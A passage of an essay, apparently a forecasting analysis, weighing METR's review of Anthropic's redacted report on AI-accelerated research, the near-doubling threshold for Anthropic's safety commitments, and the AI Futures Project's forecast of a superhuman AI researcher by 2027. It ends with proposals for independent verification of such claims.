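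METR has earned some of that trust by finding fault with Anthropic. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

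This measurement is too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference mattered because Anthropic had made a factor of two the threshold for one of its safety commitments. Rodriguez explains that by the time AI lets the company make two years of progress in one, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

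The August report makes it hard to dismiss talk of acceleration as salesmanship, because Anthropic gave the public the more modest description when it was about to sell shares. But Anthropic also benefits if it can put off an expensive commitment. An outsider who knows about both interests still can't tell whether a particular number is likely to be too high or too low.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her view deserves more weight than most reactions to the report because she has spent years modelling how AI might automate AI research. But she was interpreting her colleagues' findings, not making a new measurement.

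Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR later separated, argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it, so research should speed up somewhat before it speeds up enormously. METR's finding is the kind of early sign we would expect if he is right, but his argument gives no estimate of how long the modest stage will last.

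### From a doubled pace to 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks it will be short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. That is a stricter standard than human-level AI, so they are claiming that human-level AI is imminent, and they have stated the event, the date and their confidence.

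They estimated from METR's figures that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because labour is only one of the things research needs. If *a* is one half in the formula above, employees would have to become 2.9 times as productive to have that effect. The project then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

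| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
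| The project's full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds progress up 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. Several of the methods only extend recent growth and don't allow for AI speeding up research further, so the project thinks they may be too cautious.

The six methods share most of their evidence, so their agreement to within about a year and a half is weaker support than it looks. Some start from METR's estimate, and others from Anthropic's ratings of its own work or from the kind of staff report that METR considered very weak. If METR has mistaken a jump for a lasting change, or Anthropic's ratings are too generous, several of the dates will be wrong at once.

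The earliest date, February 2027, depends on a more doubtful assumption. In the median run of the filtered model, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September 2026. Yet when Kinniment and colleagues had public models design tests, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the researchers in the Kirgis study rejected both papers. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but a reader who doubts that AI's judgement matches a typical researcher's has reason to give that date little weight. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

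### Openness or a weak model?

The project's dates have moved a long way, first later and then earlier. In its April 2025 scenario, a superhuman programmer arrived in March 2027, though Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was then 2028. By late 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and in November he and his colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. Early in 2026 they had judged that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, but they now think AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

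A forecaster who ignored METR's report would deserve less trust, but forecasters can also revise too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if someone starts with probability *p* and revises it correctly as evidence comes in, the squares of her changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. For someone who starts at 30%, that average is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A single move from 30% to 60% adds 0.09, which is reasonable. Three moves of that size, up, down and up again, would add up to 0.27. That can happen by chance, but a forecaster who keeps doing it is probably overreacting to news. Kokotajlo's published dates are for several different milestones, so we can't properly apply this test to him.

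The more serious problem is with the model. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding progress up by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR is right, something in the model was probably wrong, and the authors agree. They looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion about what it was. Yet the filtered forecast still relies on the same model. It discards the runs that don't match METR's estimate and uses the few that remain to predict what happens next, though those runs may match for the wrong reasons. To their credit, the authors published the 4% figure and said that they had written quickly and might have made errors.

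METR's own uncertainty should also reduce their confidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that METR's central estimate is about right, and that a superhuman researcher in 2027 is 75% likely if it is and 20% likely if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 53%. The project's forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown. A 20% chance of one lasting past 2027 would lower the figure to about 42%. These inputs are invented, and someone with access to the redacted evidence might reasonably choose higher ones. But they show how a person could accept most of the project's reasoning and still put the chance below 50%.

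Zvi, by contrast, thinks the people who changed their minds after METR's report had been making a mistake all along, because the companies had been saying for months that their private evidence pointed to short timelines. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi may be right that outsiders discounted the companies too heavily. However, METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range, so it's too soon to say that he was wrong.

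Sceptics answer with evidence from ordinary work at OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam urges forecasters to become "AI empiricists" now that such data exist. He says he used little or nothing from Anthropic because it has not released data of the same detail and quality. His doubts about benchmarks apply to AECI too, but he can't use them to show that METR was wrong about Anthropic, because he has not been able to examine its internal models.

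### What would outsiders need to see?

The quickest improvement would be for a second group to examine the same evidence and make its own estimate before discussing it with METR. If both groups found that AI had nearly doubled the pace, the public would no longer be relying on one organisation's judgement. McCandlish's worry about handing rivals a roadmap would not apply if the reviewers kept the details confidential. Congress could also demand the unredacted report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested.

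Anthropic could let people test the trend without revealing its methods. It has already given METR forecasts of how a future model would perform. If it gave such forecasts to an outsider before training ended, and published them with the results, everyone could see whether the company understood its own progress. At the new rate, its best model should gain 14 or 15 AECI points in six months, up from 7 or 8 at the old rate. By the spring of 2027, that difference should be large enough to show whether the recent growth was more than a single jump.

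Other companies would have to publish comparable figures. According to Zvi, OpenAI has released data on how the perplexity of its models has improved in the first stage of training, and has asked its rivals to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A company can't easily improve it by practising for particular benchmarks, and if it changed suddenly at several companies, it would be hard to attribute the change to one company's scoring. But perplexity would not show whether AI had caused the change, or whether the models had better judgement.

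A company could measure what AI contributes by taking the best agents away from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks. METR's volunteers refused to work without AI, but an employer can decide which tools its staff use. The experiment would disrupt the company's work, since OpenAI's researchers say they would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than the agents. It would also measure only short-term effects, because a team that has stopped writing its own code may need time to remember how.

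Researchers need a different test for judgement. They could repeat the Kirgis study with the newest internal models, many more questions and reviewers who don't know which papers people wrote. If the reviewers accepted the AI's papers as often as the human-written ones, the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would depend much less on evidence that Anthropic has redacted.
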